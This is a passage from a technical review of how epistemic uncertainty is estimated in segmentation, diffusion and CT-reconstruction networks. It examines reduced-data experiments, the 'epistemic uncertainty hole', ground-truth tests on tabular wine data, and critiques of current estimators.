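In *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) trained one network on all 11 classes in CamVid and another with pedestrians and cyclists withheld. Like Kendall and Gal's second network, these networks label the pixels of a photograph and do not generate images.

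The researchers calculated the variance directly to get a dropout map without running the network many times. If dropout switches off a unit of average value a with probability p, it creates a variance of p(1 − p)a². With p = 0.5 and a = 2, the variance is 1. Each later layer multiplies the variance by its squared weights or its squared slope. The version used for this test applied dropout only once, immediately before the final layer.

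For each class, they divided the average uncertainty in the network trained with some classes withheld by the average in the network trained on everything. Uncertainty was highest along the outlines of objects, so thin objects like pedestrians, which have a lot of outline for their area, would be bright in any network's map. Comparing each class with itself removes this effect.

The withheld classes had the largest relative increase in uncertainty. This is good evidence that missing examples can raise uncertainty on the missing object, and it is more relevant to the claim about image generators than any test of reduced datasets. But Postels and colleagues report only an average for each class, so it isn't clear how many individual pedestrians stood out from the ordinary bright outlines around them.

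They also chose a favourable case, withholding pedestrians and cyclists partly because these look unlike the other classes. The two look like each other, so withholding only one might have let the network label it confidently as the other. A missing object that resembles a familiar one would be a harder test.

The softmax at the end of a labelling network suggests another reason for caution about image generators. It turns the network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, its slope is S(1 − S), where S is the probability of the first class. The slope is 0.25 when S is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when S is 0.99, so the same noise earlier in the network produces about 25 times as much spread when the network gives both labels equal probability.

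A network that never learned the label "pedestrian" cannot label a pedestrian correctly. The uncertainty map is bright there if the network spreads probability across several wrong labels, but dark if it assigns high probability to one of them, such as "pole". An unfamiliar object is less likely to raise uncertainty in an image-to-image model, because the model can draw it with the same range of colours and greys that it uses for everything else.

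### One photograph per class

Berry, Brando and Meger (2024), in *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks*, ran a reduced-data experiment on DECU, an ensemble of five diffusion models that generate an image from a class name, such as "bullfrog" or "tow truck". The training images came from ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

In this experiment, 100 randomly chosen classes had one training image each, another 100 had ten, and another 100 had a hundred. The other 700 classes kept all their images, about 1,300 each. Random assignment is a strength because classes that are hard to draw should be spread evenly over the groups, so a difference between group averages must come from how the networks were trained on each group.

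To score a class, one of the five networks turns random noise into an almost finished picture. All five then take the last denoising step from that same picture, and the score measures how far apart their results are:

I = −(1/5) Σᵢ ln[(1/5) Σⱼ exp(−‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²)]

Here μᵢ is the output of network i, in the compressed form the model works in. If all five networks agree, every exponential is 1 and the score is 0. If they are all far apart, only the term comparing each network with itself contributes, and the score approaches ln 5, or about 1.61. With two networks instead of five, a squared distance of 1 would give 0.38, and any large distance would give about 0.69. The formula estimates the mutual information between the output and the weights, which is how much one would learn about the output by finding out which network produced it.

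Berry and colleagues give each class one score, averaged over eight random starts. They also make maps by decoding the outputs into pictures and applying the formula to each pixel.

The average score fell as the number of training images rose, and the example maps were brighter for classes with fewer images. Pictures of the scarcest classes often didn't resemble the class at all. When the five networks worked separately from the start, the average similarity between their pictures (1 means identical) barely differed between classes with one training image (0.36) and ten (0.37), but it was 0.41 with a hundred and 0.51 with the full set.

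The result is weaker evidence about missing objects than it appears, because Berry and colleagues trained only a small part of each model. They took the main network and the decoder from an existing model and kept their weights frozen. In each of the five networks, they trained only the label embedding from scratch, which tells the main network which class to draw. The embedding has about 512,000 numbers, or 512 per class, compared with 456 million in the whole model. The frozen part had already learned from ImageNet what the objects look like, so the experiment reduced only the data linking a name to a kind of picture. That is a much smaller gap than never having seen the object.

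The random start of training probably increased the disagreement, because the 512 numbers for each class start at different values in each of the five networks. If every training image came up equally often, training had about 31 chances to correct these numbers for a class with one image, and about 40,000 for a class with the full set. Some of the disagreement may therefore be left over from the starting values. Showing the single image far more often would test this, since it would add training updates without adding data.

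Second, each network trained on its own random sample of images, unlike in an ordinary deep ensemble. For a class with one image, the five networks mostly learned from five different photographs, whereas for the full classes they all learned from the same ones.

The maps can't show whether uncertainty is higher at an unfamiliar object within a familiar scene, because the whole picture belongs to the scarce class. Each map also comes from a different class, such as a wall clock for one training image and a redshank for the full set, so differences between maps could come from the subject as well as the amount of data. The redshank had plenty of training images, yet its map was bright along the outlines of other birds that the ensemble might have drawn, so ordinary variety within a class can also brighten a map.

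### CT reconstruction with an eighth of the data

In *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging*, Ekmekci and Cetin (2025) trained ensembles of five generative adversarial networks on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of 11,220 images to reconstruct CT scans from 72 viewing angles. For each test scan, every network produced 128 reconstructions from different random inputs. The epistemic uncertainty map was the variance between the five networks' average reconstructions.

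Average epistemic uncertainty over 100 test scans fell as the training set grew. The example maps, all drawn on the same colour scale, darkened both overall and in particular structures. The experiment averaged 128 reconstructions per network, so only about 1/128 of the variance within a network can remain in the epistemic map. This makes the result cleaner than HyperDiff's two nearly identical maps, which used 20 reconstructions per network.

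The amount of training may again have changed along with the amount of data. The standard recipe was ten passes through the training set in batches of 16 images, which comes to about 7,000 weight updates with all the data. If the networks trained on the smallest set also made ten passes, they had fewer than 900 updates, and networks that have barely trained disagree more regardless of what the data contain. Giving every ensemble the same number of updates would separate the effect of less data from the effect of less training.

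Ekmekci and Cetin also inserted two synthetic metal implants into a test image and compared the maps with and without them. The epistemic map clearly marked the implants and the artefacts they caused in the reconstruction. Using the same scan both times controls well for anatomy, and the result agrees with Chan and colleagues' test on implants in the spine. But metal is also far brighter than tissue, and no ensemble was trained on scans with implants, so the test can't separate the effect of missing examples from that of extreme values. The study varied the training data in one test and the object in another. Comparing ensembles trained with and without implants on the same altered image would have tested directly whether the map shows what was missing from the training data.

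### The epistemic uncertainty hole

Adding training data doesn't always reduce uncertainty. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ten classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Above about a thousand images, epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, as expected, but below that size it rose as they added images. The networks trained on the least data were among those with little epistemic uncertainty.

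For classifiers, the usual measure is a difference of entropies. Entropy is highest when a prediction spreads its probability evenly and zero when it is certain:

epistemic = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Suppose two networks classify an image as cat or dog. If one gives cat a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the average prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693. Each network's own entropy is 0.325, so the epistemic part is 0.368. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the average is still 0.5, but each network's entropy is 0.688 and the epistemic part is only 0.005.

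The second pair's predictions are less informative about the photograph, yet its epistemic uncertainty is about seventy times lower, and nearly all of its uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Networks with very little training data may all make similarly uncertain predictions. That would produce a hole in epistemic uncertainty, but Fellaji and Pennerath do not establish the cause.

They then varied the size of the network, using simpler classifiers with two hidden layers. On handwritten digits, epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks grew, although one would expect it to rise because larger networks can fit the same data in more ways. On CIFAR-10, large networks trained on little data had low uncertainty where theory predicts a peak, both for ensembles of ten and for Monte Carlo dropout. Checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because for a given training set the larger networks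 tended to be more accurate.

The hole also affected the detection of foreign images. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 should be more uncertain about photographs of house numbers than about ordinary test images. Large networks trained on little data tended to be less uncertain about them, with an AUROC below 0.5. The AUROC also fell below 0.5 for small networks trained on a lot of data, which the hole doesn't explain. Detection worked well for large networks trained on plenty of data, the combination closest to current practice.

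It is unclear how far this applies to image-to-image models. Their epistemic maps usually show a variance instead of a difference of entropies, so hedging between labels doesn't lower the values. But networks trained on too little data could all output the same blurred average, which would also make the variance low. Kendall and Gal's labelling network showed no such drop in epistemic uncertainty when trained on a quarter of CamVid, which is fewer than a hundred photographs. However, each photograph contains many thousands of labelled pixels, so the dataset was larger than the image count suggests.

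### A test with known uncertainty

All these experiments assume that uncertainty ought to be high for the missing data, without knowing how high. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built tests in which they could calculate the right answer. They worked with tables of numbers, not images. They kept the real inputs from 13 datasets, such as the chemical measurements of wines, but generated the values to be predicted themselves:

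1. Draw a random function from a known prior.
2. Apply it to the real inputs and add noise of known size.
3. Condition the same prior on the resulting training data.

The third step gives the correct posterior, since the prior used to interpret the data is the one that produced them. The true epistemic uncertainty of a prediction is then

(variance of the correct posterior) + (prediction − mean of the correct posterior)²

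The second term, called the deployment gap, covers mistakes that all the networks share. Suppose four networks all predict about 0.30 for a pixel, but the correct posterior has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.01. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.01 + (0.80 − 0.30)², or 0.26, while the variance among the networks is close to zero.

In half of the tests, Wizgall and colleagues left a region of the data out of the training set. They ranked the rows by distance from the centre of the dataset and divided them into five shells, then drew a quarter of the training rows from each of the four inner shells and none from the outermost. In the other half of the tests, they drew a fifth from each shell. Both training sets had the same number of rows, so the effect of the gap can't be confused with the effect of a smaller dataset.

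Epistemic uncertainty should rise in the emptied shell. The published scores measure how well each method ranks all the test points together, so they don't show which methods' estimates rose there. Across the 17 methods, the rank correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. The methods ranked in almost the same order with and without the gap. A network that predicts its own errors and one based on evidential learning scored worst.

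A separate test on wine does show which estimators rose. The models trained only on white wines and then received red ones. Most red wines are so far from the white ones that a plain measure of distance detects them with an AUROC of 0.98. Wizgall and colleagues therefore also compared red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, where the red wines differ only in unusual combinations of measurements. The last column shows the typical epistemic uncertainty on these red wines divided by that on the matched white wines:

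| Method | AUROC, all red wines | AUROC, equal distance | Red relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 | 1.49 |
| Ensemble on random resamples | 0.960 | 0.639 | 1.30 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.566 | 1.27 |
| Variational Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.534 | 1.05 |
| Network with a Gaussian-process layer | 0.976 | 0.547 | 0.85 |
| Correct posterior variance | 0.986 | 0.643 | 1.36 |

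A Gaussian process bases its prediction for a point on that point's similarity to the training examples, so its uncertainty grows with distance from them. The last column and the bottom row come from the tests in which the random function was drawn from a Gaussian process.

Nearly every method detected the distant wines. At equal distance, the AUROC rose clearly for the two ensembles, hardly changed for the variational Gaussian process, and fell slightly for the network with a Gaussian-process layer. For Monte Carlo dropout it dropped from 0.937 to 0.528, little better than guessing, and for the last-layer Laplace method, on which BayesDiff is based, it dropped from 0.933 to 0.424.

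The two methods that missed the change were the best of the 17 at recovering the true uncertainty in the main tests. Among the wines used in this comparison, the variational Gaussian process had a correlation of 0.90 with the true variance after allowing for distance, compared with 0.37 for the deep ensemble. An estimator can therefore be accurate on familiar data and still miss a new kind of input. This evidence comes from one pair of datasets, with an average of only 134 matched wines of each colour.

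The bottom row matters most for the claim about missing data. No red wine was in the training set, yet the *correct* posterior variance separates red from white with an AUROC of only 0.643 at equal distance. A classifier trained on both colours reaches 0.954, so the two are easy to tell apart, but for many red wines the white wines already determine the answer fairly well. A perfect epistemic map could likewise show low uncertainty on an object that never appeared in training, if other training examples determined what its pixels should be.

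### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

The same tests give a standard for how closely epistemic and aleatoric estimates should agree. Some correlation is right, because a model learns less from noisy measurements and so has more epistemic uncertainty in noisy regions. The average correlation between the true posterior variance and the true noise was 0.42. Deep ensembles (0.36) and dropout (0.50) were both close to this. One method based on decision trees reached 1.00, which means its two estimates ranked every point the same way. HyperDiff's correlation of 0.962 looks much closer to that failure than to the true value, although the true correlation for CT images may differ from that for the tabular data in these tests.

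Kahl and colleagues studied how well networks that outline objects in images separate uncertainty caused by ambiguity from uncertainty caused by unfamiliar images. They argue that a proper test must check whether each of the two estimates responds to ambiguity and whether each responds to unfamiliar images, which makes four checks. A method separates the two kinds of uncertainty only if each estimate responds to its own cause and not to the other. Reinhold and colleagues made only two of these checks.

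Kahl and colleagues created ambiguity by blurring the edges of simulated objects or using lung nodules that four doctors had outlined differently. They created unfamiliarity by training on one kind of image and testing on another, for example training on benign nodules and testing on malignant ones. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty worked on the simulated data but not always on the real data. Ensembles were the most reliable across the practical tasks, and test-time augmentation was often an alternative that took less computation. That fits the stent experiment, where test-time augmentation did as well as methods that vary the weights.

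### The case that current estimators are incomplete

In a 2026 position paper, Sebastián Jiménez, Mira Jürgens and Willem Waegeman call current estimators of epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete". They mainly object that the estimators measure the spread of a model's predictions but leave out its bias, the part of the error that remains however often one retrains the model. Estimated epistemic uncertainty can therefore be very low for a strongly biased model.

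They add that the bias often ends up in the aleatoric estimate. This happens because the variance head learns the average squared error, whatever its cause. If the noise has a variance of 0.01 and the network is too simple for the task, so that its predictions are off by 0.3 on these pixels, the head will learn 0.01 + 0.3², or 0.10. Nine tenths of this "aleatoric" uncertainty would disappear with a better network.

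Wizgall and colleagues agree that bias belongs in epistemic uncertainty, and their results support the complaint. Every method they tested followed the posterior variance more closely than the full uncertainty, which includes the deployment gap. But they object to Jiménez and colleagues' target, the average error over many hypothetical training sets, because a user has one training set with particular gaps, and averaging over others hides them. Their own definition keeps the actual training set fixed. Calculating it requires the true prior, so it can't produce a better map in a hospital, and they offer it only as a standard for testing estimators.

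Other critics question whether uncertainty should be used to detect unfamiliar inputs at all. Wizgall and colleagues cite Yucen Lily Li and others, who argued in 2025 that even a good estimate of a classifier's uncertainty doesn't in general show whether an input is unfamiliar. The matched wines are a good example. The reply is that, in easy cases, methods that estimate uncertainty well also tend to detect unfamiliar inputs well. When the red wines were far from the white ones, the methods that detected the red wines best were mostly the ones that estimated uncertainty best.

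Part of the problem may be fixable for methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's internal features, which can be nearly the same for new and familiar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues found that deeper networks distorted distances between inputs more. Spectral normalization, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input, reduced the distortion. It also raised the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11 for four methods that use a single network's features. It did not help deep ensembles or dropout, which estimate uncertainty from disagreement between multiple predictions.

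### Which cue the network learned

Even with a good estimator, it is unclear where in the image the uncertainty should appear. Kahl and colleagues write that the expected location of epistemic uncertainty is unknown, so they don't judge their epistemic maps by eye. They reduce each map to one number and test whether unfamiliar images score higher than familiar ones. How they calculated that number mattered a lot, as it did for BayesDiff on stents. For example, an average over the image depends heavily on the object's size.

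Their simulated images contain spheres and cubes, and the unfamiliar versions differ in colour, shape or position. A simplified version shows why the location is hard to predict. Suppose a network learns to outline bright spheres on a dark background. It could learn to look for brightness or for a round shape, and both rules work perfectly on the training images. Two unfamiliar objects would then give different maps depending on the rule:

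| Test object | Network that learned brightness | Network that learned shape |
|---|---|---|
| Bright cube | Dark everywhere | Bright at the corners and straight edges |
| Dim sphere | Bright across the whole sphere | Dark everywhere |

Neither object appears in the training data, yet the map stays dark over either one if it shares the cue that the network relies on. Any bright areas mark the part of the object that conflicts with the cue, which may be only its corners. This could be why the map for the photograph pasted into a CT scan was bright at the tripod and the corners but not over most of the man, although fine detail explains that result at least as well.

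An ensemble helps only if its members learned different cues. If three networks rely on brightness and two rely on shape, their outputs for the bright cube will differ, and the map will show high uncertainty there.

Changing the training data can also change the cue the network relies on, even if the missing object is still left out. Suppose we add bright streaks that the network must ignore. Brightness alone no longer identifies a sphere, so the network has to learn something about shape. The map may now show high uncertainty at the bright cube, although the training set still contains no cubes.
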